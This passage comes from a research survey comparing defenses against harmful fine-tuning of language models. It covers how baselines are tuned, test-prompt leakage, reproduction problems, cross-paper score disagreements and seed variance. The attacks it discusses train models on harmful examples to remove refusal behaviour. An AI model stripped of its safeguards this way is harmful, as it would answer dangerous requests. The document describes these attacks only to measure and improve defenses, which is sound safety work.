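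| Comparison | Vaccine | RepNoise | SafeInstr | Lisa | The new defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5 values of ρ | 1 setting, no search stated | not compared | 4 values of ρ | 8 values of λ, 6 of α |
| Djuhera and colleagues | not compared | not compared | 4 amounts | not compared | 4 amounts of safety data, plus thresholds, weights and merging rules |
| Ham and colleagues | absent from the published search | absent from the published search | 100 examples, no search | 5 values of ρ | 5 projection strengths, plus data sizes, epochs and 4 datasets |
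| Zhang and colleagues | not compared | not compared | 1 rule | 2 starting models | several ranks, prompt sets and prompt counts |
| Lu and colleagues | official | not compared | not compared | official | a sensitivity analysis |

In each row the new defense received the most attention. Its designers need to show how it behaves, and a sensitivity table serves a different purpose from a search for the best score. Huang and colleagues had better settings for Booster in their own tables than the defaults they used. The harmful score is 8.3 at the defaults, 5.2 with λ set to 20, and 4.7 with α set to 0.01, while fine-tune accuracy hardly changes.

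Still, researchers know where their own new method works and fails, but they seldom know this about a rival method. An unlucky hyperparameter choice for one baseline, as with Booster's λ, can easily affect the results more than a real difference between two methods.

Ham and colleagues' search for Lisa shows how this happens. Their published results, on Llama3-8B-Instruct with GSM8K, are:

| Lisa's ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
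|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 0.1 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 55.8 | 69.1 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 69.1 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 70.8 |

For the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 1 and chose 0.01. If Ham and colleagues had used that value, Lisa would have scored 73.6, close to the undefended model's 75.2, and readers would have concluded that it does nothing. Searching only the same range would have led them to choose 1 and report 55.8. They tried higher values and found one that removes most of the harm without reducing accuracy. The value of 0.01 may still have suited Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model, task and length of training.

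Whether a search range extends past the best value matters more than how many values it includes. Ham and colleagues also tried ρ = 20, saw the harmful score rise slightly, and could be fairly sure that 10 was close to the best. By contrast, Djuhera and colleagues' results give no sign that SafeInstr had reached its best. In all sixteen of their comparisons (four models, two tasks and two sets of harmful prompts), adding safe examples lowered the harmful score or left it unchanged, up to the limit of 2,500. Task accuracy was also highest, or tied for highest, at 2,500.

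In the same search, Llama-2 trained on PubMedQA has a harmful score of 12.5 without a defense on DirectHarm, one of the two prompt sets. The score rises to 26.0 with 100 safe examples, 18.8 with 500, and 15.2 with 1,000. Only with 2,500 does SafeInstr roughly match the undefended model, at 12.2. The other prompt set shows a similar pattern. Safe answers should not double a model's harmfulness, so chance or some other difference between the runs is a more likely cause. A team that tested only 100 examples would have reported that SafeInstr makes Llama-2 more harmful.

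Djuhera and colleagues deserve credit for matching resources, which is unusual. They drew the safety data for their own method from the same collection as SafeInstr's and tried the same four amounts. In the GuardSpace experiments, the baselines train LoRA adapters of rank 8, while GuardSpace builds rank-128 adapters from 128 components of each weight matrix. GuardSpace can therefore adjust far more parameters than the baselines in any matrix that both train. This may partly explain its higher accuracy, and searching over the baselines' safety settings would not correct for it.

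The strongest rival to Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace was AsFT, a defense that discourages weight changes pointing away from the direction of the original alignment. They set AsFT's main coefficient, λ, to 1 and don't mention trying other values. Ham and colleagues tried five values of λ on their own model. The harmful score was 38.0 at λ = 1, the worst of the five, and 26.0 at λ = 10, which they used. If Llama-2 behaves the same way, part of GuardSpace's lead over AsFT comes from how λ was set. GuardSpace would probably still rank first, because its harmful score averages only 2.4.

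### Tuning on the test

A careful experimenter chooses settings on one set of harmful prompts and reports scores on another. Otherwise the experimenter may pick a setting that happens to suit the test prompts, and its score will look better than it would on new ones.

Ham and colleagues picked settings for the six baselines in their search by looking at the test results. For each baseline, the chosen setting's scores match those in their comparison of tasks to the decimal. The practice is common, and it is visible here because they published the whole search. It mostly helped the baselines, which received their best settings for the same prompts used to evaluate them. Ham and colleagues chose the strength of their own merging step and the dataset for their own adapters the same way. The dataset they chose scored 8.4, while the alternatives scored between 11.9 and 14.1.

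Choosing the "best" setting also took judgment. They wanted a good balance of safety and accuracy, and for three of the six baselines they passed over a setting with a lower harmful score. For Antidote, for example, they chose a setting with a harmful score of 25.3 and an accuracy of 74.7% over one with 20.6 and 72.1%. These choices affect the order of the baselines but not the new method's first place, because none of the rejected settings comes near its harmful score of 8.4.

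Djuhera and colleagues likewise chose the version of SafeInstr that scored safest on the prompts used in their final table. This matters little here, because the scores fall so steadily as examples are added that almost any other set of prompts would have led them to the same choice.

Their own method, SafeMERGE, leaves more room for luck. They picked its safety-trained model, layer-replacement threshold and blending weight by results on the test prompts, and the best threshold ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 across models. The threshold plots use DirectHarm, so the second prompt set, HexPhi, gives a partial check. SafeMERGE has the lowest harmful score of the five defenses, or ties for it, in seven of eight comparisons on DirectHarm and six of eight on HexPhi. If it had merely been fitted to DirectHarm, its ranking would have dropped more on HexPhi.

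Bianchi and colleagues had warned that too many safe examples make a model refuse innocent questions. Choosing the safest version therefore risks excessive refusal, which can't be measured with either prompt set. Mathematics problems and biomedical questions rarely sound dangerous, so accuracy on them would stay high even if the model had become far too cautious elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues divided BeaverTails into separate parts for the attacker's training data, the evaluation prompts and the questions available to the defender. They could have avoided the problem by adding a fourth part used only for choosing settings, which would have required no more than some extra runs.

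### When the original is missing

Some ports differ from the original because the experimenters could not obtain the original code. Vaccine and Booster have public code from their inventors, which is one reason Lu and colleagues could use official configurations. But the public code for Antidote is an unofficial reimplementation.

A method that is easy to program can still be hard to reproduce if its data is unavailable. RESTA makes a fine-tuned model safer by training a second, harmful model and subtracting its adapter's weights. Djuhera and colleagues could not obtain the harmful dataset that RESTA's inventors had used, so they tried two substitutes, AdvBench and HarmfulQA. A Llama-2 trained on AdvBench gave harmful answers to 38.3% of the DirectHarm prompts, while one trained on HarmfulQA did so for 94.0%. Since RESTA subtracts whatever the harmful model has learned, its results depend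 on which dataset is used to train that model. Djuhera and colleagues disclose the substitution, so readers can give the RESTA results less weight.

Zhang and colleagues list SaLoRA, which keeps the adapter's effects away from the features that support refusals, among their baselines in the main text. They explain in an appendix that they left it out because their reproduction consistently performed worse than every other baseline.

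There is a decent argument for omitting the SaLoRA scores. If the port was faulty, printing them would have misrepresented the method, and other authors might have copied the numbers. The omission also didn't favor GuardSpace, which would have had one more rival to outperform in the table. But the GuardSpace paper treated a port that came last as a failed reproduction and accepted every port that did better, even though a port with a milder fault would finish mid-table and go unnoticed. A port should be judged by whether it matches the original result in the original setup, which can't be determined from its rank among rivals. Printing the SaLoRA scores with a warning and the settings tried would have been more useful, because the next team to attempt a port now has to start from nothing.

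If a defense's inventors release a checkpoint of their defended model, a rival can attack it directly, without rewriting code or choosing settings. But a checkpoint covers only one base model and one purpose. A RepNoise checkpoint built on Llama-2-7B-chat would not have helped Rosati and colleagues, who needed every method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and aimed at biology. SafeInstr and Lisa cannot be released as finished checkpoints because they act while the model trains on the user's data.

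Availability also affects which baselines are included. Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE only with methods that need no special alignment procedure, arguing that practitioners want something that works with standard software, so their tables omit Vaccine and RepNoise. A defense with awkward code may lose few comparisons because few people run it.

### Official defaults or a fresh search?

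Lu and colleagues' policy of using official settings gives rival authors no room to quietly weaken a baseline, and anyone can check the settings against the repository. The policy also takes little effort and resembles what many users would do, because a company that downloads a defense will probably begin with the values in the instructions.

A deeper argument for fixed settings is that tuning can rely on information the provider would not have. In Ham and colleagues' scenario, the provider does not know whether a user's data contains harmful examples or what they look like, but anyone who tunes Lisa against data containing 10% BeaverTails examples knows both. A defense that works only after such tuning may fail on an unfamiliar attack, and a test with fixed settings would expose this.

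Default settings may transfer poorly because they are specific to a particular model, adapter and length of training. The same value of Booster's α, for example, has a different effect in an adapter with eight times the scaling. Lisa's results on Llama3-8B-Instruct show that a value taken from a respected paper can almost completely disable a defense. A low score with official settings is fair evidence that the method does not work on the new model without retuning, but poor evidence that it can't work there.

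Experimenters can answer the second question with a fresh search if they put the same effort into each method and keep the test prompts out of the search. Training time is rarely a good reason to skip it. Ham and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on one A100 GPU takes 4.2 minutes with SafeInstr and 11.4 minutes with Lisa, so their whole search for Lisa needed about an hour of training. RepNoise is the exception because it has two weights to tune and a long alignment stage.

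The fairest practice would be to report two results for each important baseline, one with the official settings and one after a search whose range and prompts are disclosed. If the new method beats both, the claim that it is superior is much stronger. If it beats only the first, it may still be easier to use, but its authors have not shown that it is safer. It would also help to run each port once in the original setup before moving it, as the TamperBench developers did for T-Vaccine, because a port that fails there needs fixing before anyone tunes it.

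## Does the same baseline get the same score in different papers?

In Huang and colleagues' Booster experiments, Vaccine has a harmful score of 55.2 on SST2 at a harmful ratio of 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran Vaccine as a baseline for BECON, got 44.2 with the same base model, task and harmful ratio. Vaccine did worse in the BECON experiments despite this lower score, because it raised the harmful score from the undefended model's 36.3. In the Booster experiments, it lowered the score slightly from 61.7.

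### Six methods, five teams

Four teams report SST2 results at p = 0.2 and four report GSM8K results at p = 0.1, all with 1,000 user examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fine-tuning-stage defense that removes the part of each user-data update that works against refusal training. It uses SafeInstr and Lisa as baselines. The table gives harmful scores, rounded to one decimal.

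| Task and team | Starting model | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise | SafeInstr | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 61.7 | 55.2 | 55.5 | – | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| SST2, Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 36.3 | 44.2 | – | – | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| SST2, Lu and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 61.9 | – | – | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| SST2, Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 54.1 | – | – | 32.7 | 43.3 | – |
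| GSM8K, Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 23.2 | 10.5 | 23.8 | – | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 15.6 | 13.1 | – | – | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Lu and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 71.1 | 64.3 | – | – | 40.4 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K, Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | – | – | 19.6 | 29.9 | – |
| GSM8K, Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B | – | 60.9 | 57.2 | – | – | 58.1 |

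None of these teams compared SafeInstr with Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster in one experiment. RepNoise has scores from only two teams, and one of these has no undefended model beside it. (Nguyen's team did rerun RepNoise, but only against open-weight attacks.)

The setups differ in more than the starting model:

| Team | Judge and test prompts | LoRA alpha ÷ rank | Fine-tuning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
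| Huang and colleagues | BeaverTails classifier, 1,000 | 0.125 | 20 epochs, batches of 10 | not stated |
| Nguyen and colleagues | BeaverTails classifier, 699 | 0.125 | 20 epochs, batches of 16 | mean of 3 seeds |
| Lu and colleagues | BeaverTails classifier, 1,000 | 1 | 20 epochs, batches of 32 | not stated |
| Yi and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 1,000 | 2 | 10 epochs, batches of 10 | not stated |
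| Ham and colleagues | BeaverTails classifier, number not stated | 2 | 3 epochs, batch size not stated | mean of 3 seeds for SFT, SafeInstr and Lisa |

Some differences affect only one entry. Yi's team gave every defense 100 safe examples, including Lisa, which could use 5,000 in the Booster experiments. Ham's team tuned Lisa and took the provider's data from a different source than the attacker's. Only the two Llama2-7B rows for each task are similar enough to compare in detail.

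### The closest match

For SST2, Huang's and Nguyen's teams both aligned Llama2-7B themselves on about 5,000 examples, then trained it on 1,000 user examples, 200 of them harmful. They used the same LoRA rank and alpha, optimizer, weight decay, learning rates, number of epochs, prompt template and judge.

Nguyen's team used batches of 16, which give about 1,260 updates over 20 epochs, compared with 2,000 for batches of ten. They also raised the learning rate gradually during the first tenth of training. Both changes make the attack milder. In the Booster experiments at p = 0.1, halving the user data from 1,000 to 500 examples also halved the updates from 2,000 to 1,000, and the undefended score fell from 33.7 to 13.6. Having fewer harmful examples contributed to that drop, but a shorter attack could plausibly explain much of the 25-point gap between the two undefended models.

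The papers also use different data. Nguyen and colleagues observed that in the filtered BeaverTails files used in the RepNoise and Booster experiments, some material appears in more than one of the alignment, attack and test sets, so they built three separate sets. Overlap can bias a score in either direction, because the model has already been trained to answer a test question harmfully if it appears in the attack data, or to refuse it if it appears in the alignment data. The overlap may also help Booster and RepNoise, since both train on harmful answers that could resemble the attacker's more closely than intended.

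Despite all this, Booster is the safest of the four shared methods in both experiments, and Lisa is second. Vaccine and the undefended model swap third and fourth place.

Nguyen's team does not report Vaccine's strength, ρ, which is the most important missing detail for that defense. A badly chosen ρ could explain the swap, but a completely broken port is unlikely. When the team fine-tuned the Vaccine model on clean GSM8K data, its harmful score was 1.3, against 2.1 for the undefended model. Vaccine had therefore clearly taught the model to refuse, and the weakness appeared only under attack.

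Nguyen's team ran three tasks on each of three models (Llama2-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B) at p = 0.2, and Vaccine did worse than no defense in six of the nine combinations. In Huang's attack experiments, Vaccine did worse than no defense only on AlpacaEval, where it scored 43.4 and SFT scored 40.7.

### The same comparison on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues give two different sets of GSM8K scores for what should be the same experiment, Llama2-7B at p = 0.1. In their main comparison of tasks, SFT scores 14.8, Vaccine 3.7, Lisa 5.1 and Booster 6.4. In the appendix, the scores are 23.2, 10.5, 10.0 and 9.5, respectively.

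The appendix also has results for p = 0.05, where the SFT and RepNoise entries match the main comparison exactly in both harmful score and accuracy. The main GSM8K column therefore probably comes from p = 0.05 and is mislabeled. A reader who relied on that column would think Vaccine fell from first place to third when Nguyen's team reran it at p = 0.1. With the appendix figures, the order is the same in both papers: Booster, Lisa, Vaccine, SFT.

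The two teams' templates may differ slightly, because Huang's team reports using a template with an instruction and an input throughout, while the GSM8K template that Nguyen's team prints has only an instruction. Each cell in the next table gives the score from Huang's team, then the one from Nguyen's.

| Method | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.8 / 10.7 | 23.2 / 15.6 | 32.4 / 19.1 | 40.0 / 23.9 |
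| Vaccine | 4.5 / 7.2 | 10.5 / 13.1 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 24.6 / 23.6 |
| Lisa | 4.9 / 3.1 | 10.0 / 3.8 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 5.9 |
| Booster | 7.7 / 1.8 | 9.5 / 2.9 | 11.4 / 5.1 | 17.3 / 9.1 |

Vaccine's effect differs between the two papers, even though its scores are the closest of any method's, never more than three points apart. The attack was much milder in Nguyen's experiments, so every other method scored lower there, but Vaccine scored about the same. At p = 0.2, Vaccine lowers the harmful score by 15 points in the other paper and barely at all in Nguyen's.

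Accuracy on the mathematics problems is more consistent between the two papers. At p = 0.1, Booster has the highest accuracy of the four methods in both (18.1% and 16.5%), and Lisa has the lowest (11.8% and 9.6%).

BECON has the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception is Qwen2-7B on GSM8K, where BECON scores 2.5 and Booster 2.2. BECON averages 3.4 over six harmful ratios on GSM8K, including clean data, compared with 4.4 for Lisa and 5.6 for Booster. Booster scores slightly lower than BECON on clean data and at p = 0.05, and BECON is the safest method from p = 0.1 upwards.

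One of BECON's two components also serves as a check on the Booster port. It is nearly the same as Booster's penalty but puts extra weight on the examples that react most to the simulated attack. On GSM8K at p = 0.2, this component alone gives a harmful score of 10.4, close to the port's 9.1.

### Correcting for the undefended score

A harmful score depends on the strength of the attack, the difficulty of the test prompts and the strictness of the judge, as well as on the defense. The undefended model faces all of these too, so its score indicates how severe the test was. An obvious correction is the relative reduction,

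R = 1 − D/S

where D is the defended model's harmful score and S the undefended model's. R is 100% for a defense that removes all harm, zero for one that does nothing, and negative for one that makes matters worse.

| Setting and team | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, p = 0.2, Huang and colleagues | 11% | 37% | 59% |
| SST2, p = 0.2, Nguyen and colleagues | −22% | 37% | 61% |
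| SST2, p = 0.2, Lu and colleagues | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| GSM8K, p = 0.1, Huang and colleagues | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| GSM8K, p = 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues | 16% | 76% | 81% |
| GSM8K, p = 0.1, Lu and colleagues | 10% | 43% | −1% |

The correction works very well for the closest match. Lisa's raw scores on SST2 differ by 16 points, but both teams find that Lisa removes 37% of the harm. Booster's two figures are within two percentage points of each other. The agreement is much weaker on GSM8K, so the SST2 result may be partly due to luck.

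The formula cancels errors that scale both scores by the same factor. If a judge misses one harmful answer in five, D and S both shrink by a fifth and R stays the same. False alarms don't cancel, because a judge that flags 3% of safe answers adds almost three points to a true score of 5 but only about one point to a true score of 60. This makes a good defense look worse than it is.

A more serious problem is that the undefended score has a ceiling. In Huang's SST2 experiments at p = 0.1, increasing the user data from 2,000 to 2,500 examples raised the undefended score only from 74.0 to 75.3, but raised Booster's from 33.6 to 50.9. Booster's relative reduction fell from 55% to 32%, although the team, model and task were the same. Once an attack has eliminated nearly all the refusals it can, strengthening it hardly changes the undefended score but can still make a defense much less effective.

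This helps explain the results from Lu and colleagues. Their undefended model already scores 67.9 on SST2 with 5% harmful data, and raising the share to 30% increases the score only to 74.3. The fair comparison is with Huang's heaviest attack, which uses 2,500 examples. Under that attack, SFT scores 75.3, Vaccine 73.8, Lisa 51.5 and Booster 50.9. At p = 0.1, Lu's team reports 67.8 for SFT, 61.4 for Vaccine, 52.5 for Lisa and 59.8 for Booster. Booster's large advantage over Lisa had therefore already disappeared under a strong enough attack in data from Huang's team, which invented Booster. On GSM8K with 2,000 examples, Huang's team even found Lisa far ahead, at 9.8 to Booster's 38.5.

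In Lu's experiments on GSM8K, Booster performs about the same as no defense. The strength of the attack doesn't fully explain this failure, and the changed adapter scaling may also contribute.

Comparing rank order is a simpler correction because it ignores the size of the scores. Four methods form six pairs. Huang's and Nguyen's teams agree on the order of five pairs for SST2 and all six for GSM8K. Huang's and Lu's teams agree on four for SST2 at p = 0.2. But a tiny gap counts as much as a huge one in a ranking. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster are within one point of each other in Huang's GSM8K results, so the agreement there could easily have been less than perfect.

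Neither correction can be applied to the three alignment-stage scores from Ham and colleagues. There is no undefended score to divide them by, and borrowing the 75.2 from Llama3-8B-Instruct would mix two starting models. RepNoise ranks first and Vaccine last in Ham's results, while RepNoise ranks last by a wide margin in Huang's GSM8K results. But only 3.7 points separate the best and worst of Ham's scores, so they are weak evidence about which of the three defenses is safer.

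### SafeInstr depends on the harmful ratio

SafeInstr has no single typical score. Yi and colleagues report an average of 22.8 on SST2, but this combines 3.1 at p = 0.05 with 37.5 at p = 0.25:

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, SST2 | – | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | – | – | – |
| Ham and colleagues, GSM8K | 7.9 | – | 19.6 | – | – | – | 50.5 | 66.3 | 74.0 |

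Averaging the scores at Ham's five ratios the same way would give 43.7, nearly twice as high, mainly because those ratios include much heavier attacks. The two rows overlap at p = 0.1, where the raw scores are only three points apart. Both teams used 100 safe examples at that ratio, but their models, tasks and judges differed. Their undefended scores were 51.0 and 75.2, and SafeInstr removed 67% and 74% of the harm, respectively.

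Yi's team attributes the steep rise to conflicting gradients, with more harmful user data producing updates that point further away from those that teach refusal. In their measurements, the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is negative when they conflict, fell from 0.02 for clean data to −0.16 for entirely harmful data. The rise could also have a simpler explanation because, as in Ham's experiments, the number of safe examples stayed at 100 while the number of harmful ones grew. Increasing the safe examples in proportion to the harmful ones would help separate the two explanations.

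Other teams' results for SafeInstr vary even when the user data is harmless. Ham's team found that it lowered the score from 33.0 to 7.9, a much larger drop than in Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace experiments or Djuhera and colleagues' biomedical test of Llama-2. The undefended model was already fairly safe in both of those, so SafeInstr had little to improve.

### Orderings that recur and orderings that flip

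All five teams found Lisa safer than no defense in every comparison, across nine models and harmful ratios from zero to one. This is the most dependable result in the literature covered here, though the margin is sometimes small. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with SST2, Yi's team measured an average over five ratios of 50.2 with Lisa and 53.1 with no defense.

Three teams ran both Lisa and Vaccine, and Lisa also beat Vaccine in all their tests with at least 1,000 examples and a true p of at least 0.1. It won on AlpacaEval's smaller dataset too. The order can change when there is less harmful data. In Huang's experiments at p = 0.05, Vaccine was ahead on both SST2 and GSM8K.

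A less obvious pattern concerns the task. Lisa's relative reduction is roughly twice as large on GSM8K as on SST2 for four of the teams:

| Team | SST2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, p = 0.2 | 37% | 63% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, p = 0.2 | 37% | 76% |
| Lu and colleagues, p = 0.1 | 23% | 43% |
| Yi and colleagues, mean of five ratios | 33% | 75% |
| Ham and colleagues, p = 0.1 | 65% | 64% |

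Ham's team is the exception. It fine-tuned on SST2 with ten times the learning rate it used for GSM8K, which may have changed the balance between the tasks. The other four rows suggest that averaging over tasks hides a real property of Lisa.

SafeInstr and Lisa change rank within papers as well as between them. In Yi's experiments with Gemma-3-4B-IT, SafeInstr is ten points safer on SST2, while Lisa is nearly thirteen points safer on GSM8K. Despite these differences, their averages over three tasks are nearly equal, at 21.27 for SafeInstr and 21.23 for Lisa.

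These flips are consistent across the two teams. Both find SafeInstr safer than Lisa for Llama3-8B-Instruct on SST2, but Lisa safer for a Gemma model on GSM8K, by 20.9 to 8.2 in Yi's experiments and 18.5 to 7.7 in Ham's. Both also find Lisa safer on their Qwen models, though they tested these on different tasks. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the model and task, and a team that tested only one combination could honestly report either order.

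The results for Booster and Lisa are harder to reconcile. Booster is safer in seven of Nguyen's nine combinations, and both losses are on GSM8K. In Huang's comparison of tasks, Booster wins easily on SST2 and AGNEWS but loses on AlpacaEval by 36.7 to 14.3, so the four-task averages are almost equal (14.6 for Booster and 15.0 for Lisa). Lu's team finds nearly the reverse, with Lisa winning on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, and Booster only on AlpacaEval. Differences in attack strength can explain some of this, but not why the AlpacaEval result is reversed.

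### Do methods score better in their inventors' papers?

If researchers neglect rival methods, a defense should look better when its inventors run it. Only Booster allows a strict test, with one paper by its inventors and three by rivals, two of which include an undefended model for comparison. In its inventors' results, the relative reduction is 59% for both settings in the earlier table. Nguyen's team got 61% and 81%, and Lu's got 10% and −1%. Booster therefore looked better in one rival team's results than in its inventors', but had little or no effect in the other's.

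A looser test also includes Vaccine and Lisa, since the same laboratory invented both and ran them as baselines for Booster. Across the two settings, this gives thirteen comparisons between the laboratory's relative reductions and those of Nguyen's, Lu's or Ham's team. The laboratory's figure is higher in seven, about as many as expected by chance. These seven are three of the four comparisons for Vaccine, two of four for Booster and two of five for Lisa.

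The results differ much more clearly by rival team. The inventors' figure is higher than Lu's team's in five of six comparisons, but higher than Nguyen's team's in only two of six, both for Vaccine. Nguyen's team kept the original model, adapter scaling and learning rates, while Lu's team changed the model and the scaling. Changes to the original setup therefore explain the pattern better than a general bias against rivals.

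The test is weak, however, because the inventors' figures all come from one paper and the rivals' figures from only three. Huang's team also had mixed incentives, since strong results for Vaccine or Lisa would have made Booster look less impressive. The team's results for Vaccine vary too. In its Antidote experiments, Vaccine was no better than no defense. Yi and colleagues aren't independent rivals, because Tiansheng Huang, the lead author of the Lisa and Booster papers, is also an author of their paper. The comparison excludes RepNoise and SafeInstr because their inventors tested them in different settings.

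Each of the five papers also introduces a defense that gets the best overall results in most of that paper's comparisons. Booster is the only one that another of these teams reran. For BECON, SafeGrad and the new methods from Lu's and Ham's teams, these papers report only the inventors' own results.

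## How far does a score move when only the seed changes?

Papers would still disagree somewhat even if every team used identical settings, because training a model involves chance. Running the same script twice with different seeds will usually produce two different harmful scores. A typical difference of one point would leave most published rankings unchanged, but a difference of ten could change many of them.

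### Where chance enters a run

The order of the training data matters because each update starts from the weights left by the last one. A model trained on several harmful examples in its final batches may therefore end up less safe than one trained on them earlier. The starting values of the LoRA matrices matter too. In the standard method, one matrix of each pair starts at zero and the other at random values. The adapter therefore has no effect at first, but the random values affect which changes it can make first. Many training scripts also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter at each step.

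Experimenters usually draw the user's examples from larger datasets, and the seed may control this draw too. Some defenses add their own randomness. RepNoise compares the model's representations with freshly sampled noise, and Booster draws a batch of harmful answers at every alignment step.

Testing adds more randomness if the model samples its answers. The temperature setting controls how random this sampling is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word.

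Fixing the seed doesn't remove every difference between runs. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change from run to run or from chip to chip. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and thousands of updates can amplify the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used three types of GPU, so two of their runs with the same seed could differ in this way.

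"Three seeds" can mean aligning one model and attacking that checkpoint three times, or repeating both the alignment and the attack with each seed. The first method doesn't measure how much scores vary with the alignment seed. This variation matters because one checkpoint often supplies a whole row of a results table, so a favorable alignment seed improves every score in that row.

### Who reports the spread?

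Three of the five teams compared in the previous section don't state how many runs each score is based on. Nguyen's team reports using three seeds, but its main tables for fine-tuning services show only the averages. For instance, BECON scores 3.3 and Booster 4.0 on Qwen2-7B with SST2, and readers can't tell from the table whether chance could produce that gap.

In a conference checklist that asks for error bars, Nguyen and colleagues answer that their many models, datasets and attack settings provide enough evidence of statistical significance. A lead that recurs in eight of nine combinations of model and task is unlikely to be luck if the nine are independent, but they involve only three models. If the tasks on each model share an aligned checkpoint, chance variation in that checkpoint affects all of them, and the evidence is closer to three independent results than to nine.

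Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, say that researchers tend to run experiments only once because of the computing required. That reason is fairly weak for these defenses. By Huang and colleagues' timings, attacking a finished checkpoint with five seeds takes half an hour, and even five complete runs of RepNoise, the slowest method they timed, would take only about 14 hours.

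### RepNoise and BECON change places

The clearest case of a ranking that depends on the seed comes from Nguyen and colleagues' open-weight tests, in which the attacker trains Llama2-7B on harmful data alone. They used one seed for their main open-weight tables to save computing time. RepNoise beat their own defense, BECON, both after 20 epochs (15.74 against 27.47, where lower is better) and when the attacker used a learning rate of 5e-5 (9.63 against 34.33). Most readers would treat the second gap, about 25 points, as decisive.

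They then ran both defenses with two more seeds at these two settings:

| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 5e-5 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Learning rate 5e-5 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

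RepNoise beats BECON only with the first seed, which is the one used in the main tables. Averaged across seeds, BECON is almost seven points safer after 20 epochs, and the two are nearly equal at the higher learning rate. The standard deviations across seeds in these two settings are 14.84 and 20.06 for RepNoise, compared with 1.66 and 0.79 for BECON.

With either of the other seeds, RepNoise would not have been ahead at 20 epochs in the earlier example, where it seemed to overtake BECON as the attack grew longer.

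RepNoise's average score at the higher learning rate was 32.68, but no single run scored close to that. One model was well protected and two were badly damaged. Whether this instability hurts the defender depends on which stage causes it. If the attack causes it, an attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so RepNoise's worst scores matter most. If the alignment stage causes it, the defender can make several RepNoise checkpoints, attack each one and release the one that resists best.

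Nguyen and colleagues don't specify which stages they repeated. For each defense, the three seeds rank in the same order under both attacks, as one would expect if each seed had its own checkpoint and both attacks were run on it. This is weak evidence, since the order would match by chance one time in six for each defense. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues separately checked the stability of RepNoise by rerunning it with five seeds.

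### Only the losses got a second run

Nguyen and colleagues chose these two settings because RepNoise had won there. They were right to suspect the result, but checking only the settings where their own method lost biases the overall comparison in its favor.

Suppose a team compares its own defense with an equally good one, testing both once under each of twelve attacks. The team's defense will lose about six of these comparisons by chance. If the team reruns only those six with two more seeds and averages all three runs, about 30% of the losses will turn into wins, assuming normally distributed errors, so a score of 6–6 will become roughly 8–4. The same share of the wins would turn into losses if the team reran them too.

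The open-weight tables contain eleven distinct attack settings. RepNoise had the lower score in four of them, but the team reran only two of those four with extra seeds. The other two were 50 epochs, where RepNoise scored 43.35 and BECON 50.21, and a learning rate of 5e-4, where RepNoise scored 52.36 and BECON 54.79. The team also ran no extra seeds for the settings BECON narrowly won, such as 75 epochs (50.50 to RepNoise's 53.51) and the highest learning rate (54.51 to 56.08).

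Booster is another rival method that was run with only one seed. In an appendix, it scores lower than BECON in five of the six tests of attack length, by at most 3.15 points. After 20 epochs, Booster's single score is 24.32, while BECON's three scores range from 24.57 to 27.47. With more runs of Booster, either method could come out ahead.

In the two settings the team reran, the bias favors RepNoise. The team picked these settings because RepNoise had done well with the first seed, and the average still includes that seed. With the new seeds alone, BECON leads by 24.6 to 40.6 after 20 epochs and by 33.0 to 44.2 at the higher learning rate. The extra runs are good evidence against RepNoise's two largest wins, but they can't show which defense is better across all eleven settings. For that, the team would have to rerun every setting, or at least choose which ones to rerun without looking at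 which defense had won.

### Three sets of planned repeats

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports the largest set of repeats. Its defense, SEAM, makes a model lose its general abilities when somebody trains it on harmful data. Wang, Zhu and Wang attacked an undefended Llama-2 chat model and a SEAM model with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, and repeated each experiment with 20 seeds. Their harmful score is the average of a classifier's scores rather than the percentage of flagged answers, so a point on their scale may not equal a point in other papers.

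At the lowest learning rate, 2e-5, the undefended model averages 47.3 with a standard deviation of 6.5. At the four higher rates, it averages between 77.5 and 80.4, with standard deviations of at most 1.9. The undefended model is a public checkpoint, so its alignment is the same in all 20 runs, and the spread comes from the attack and the test.

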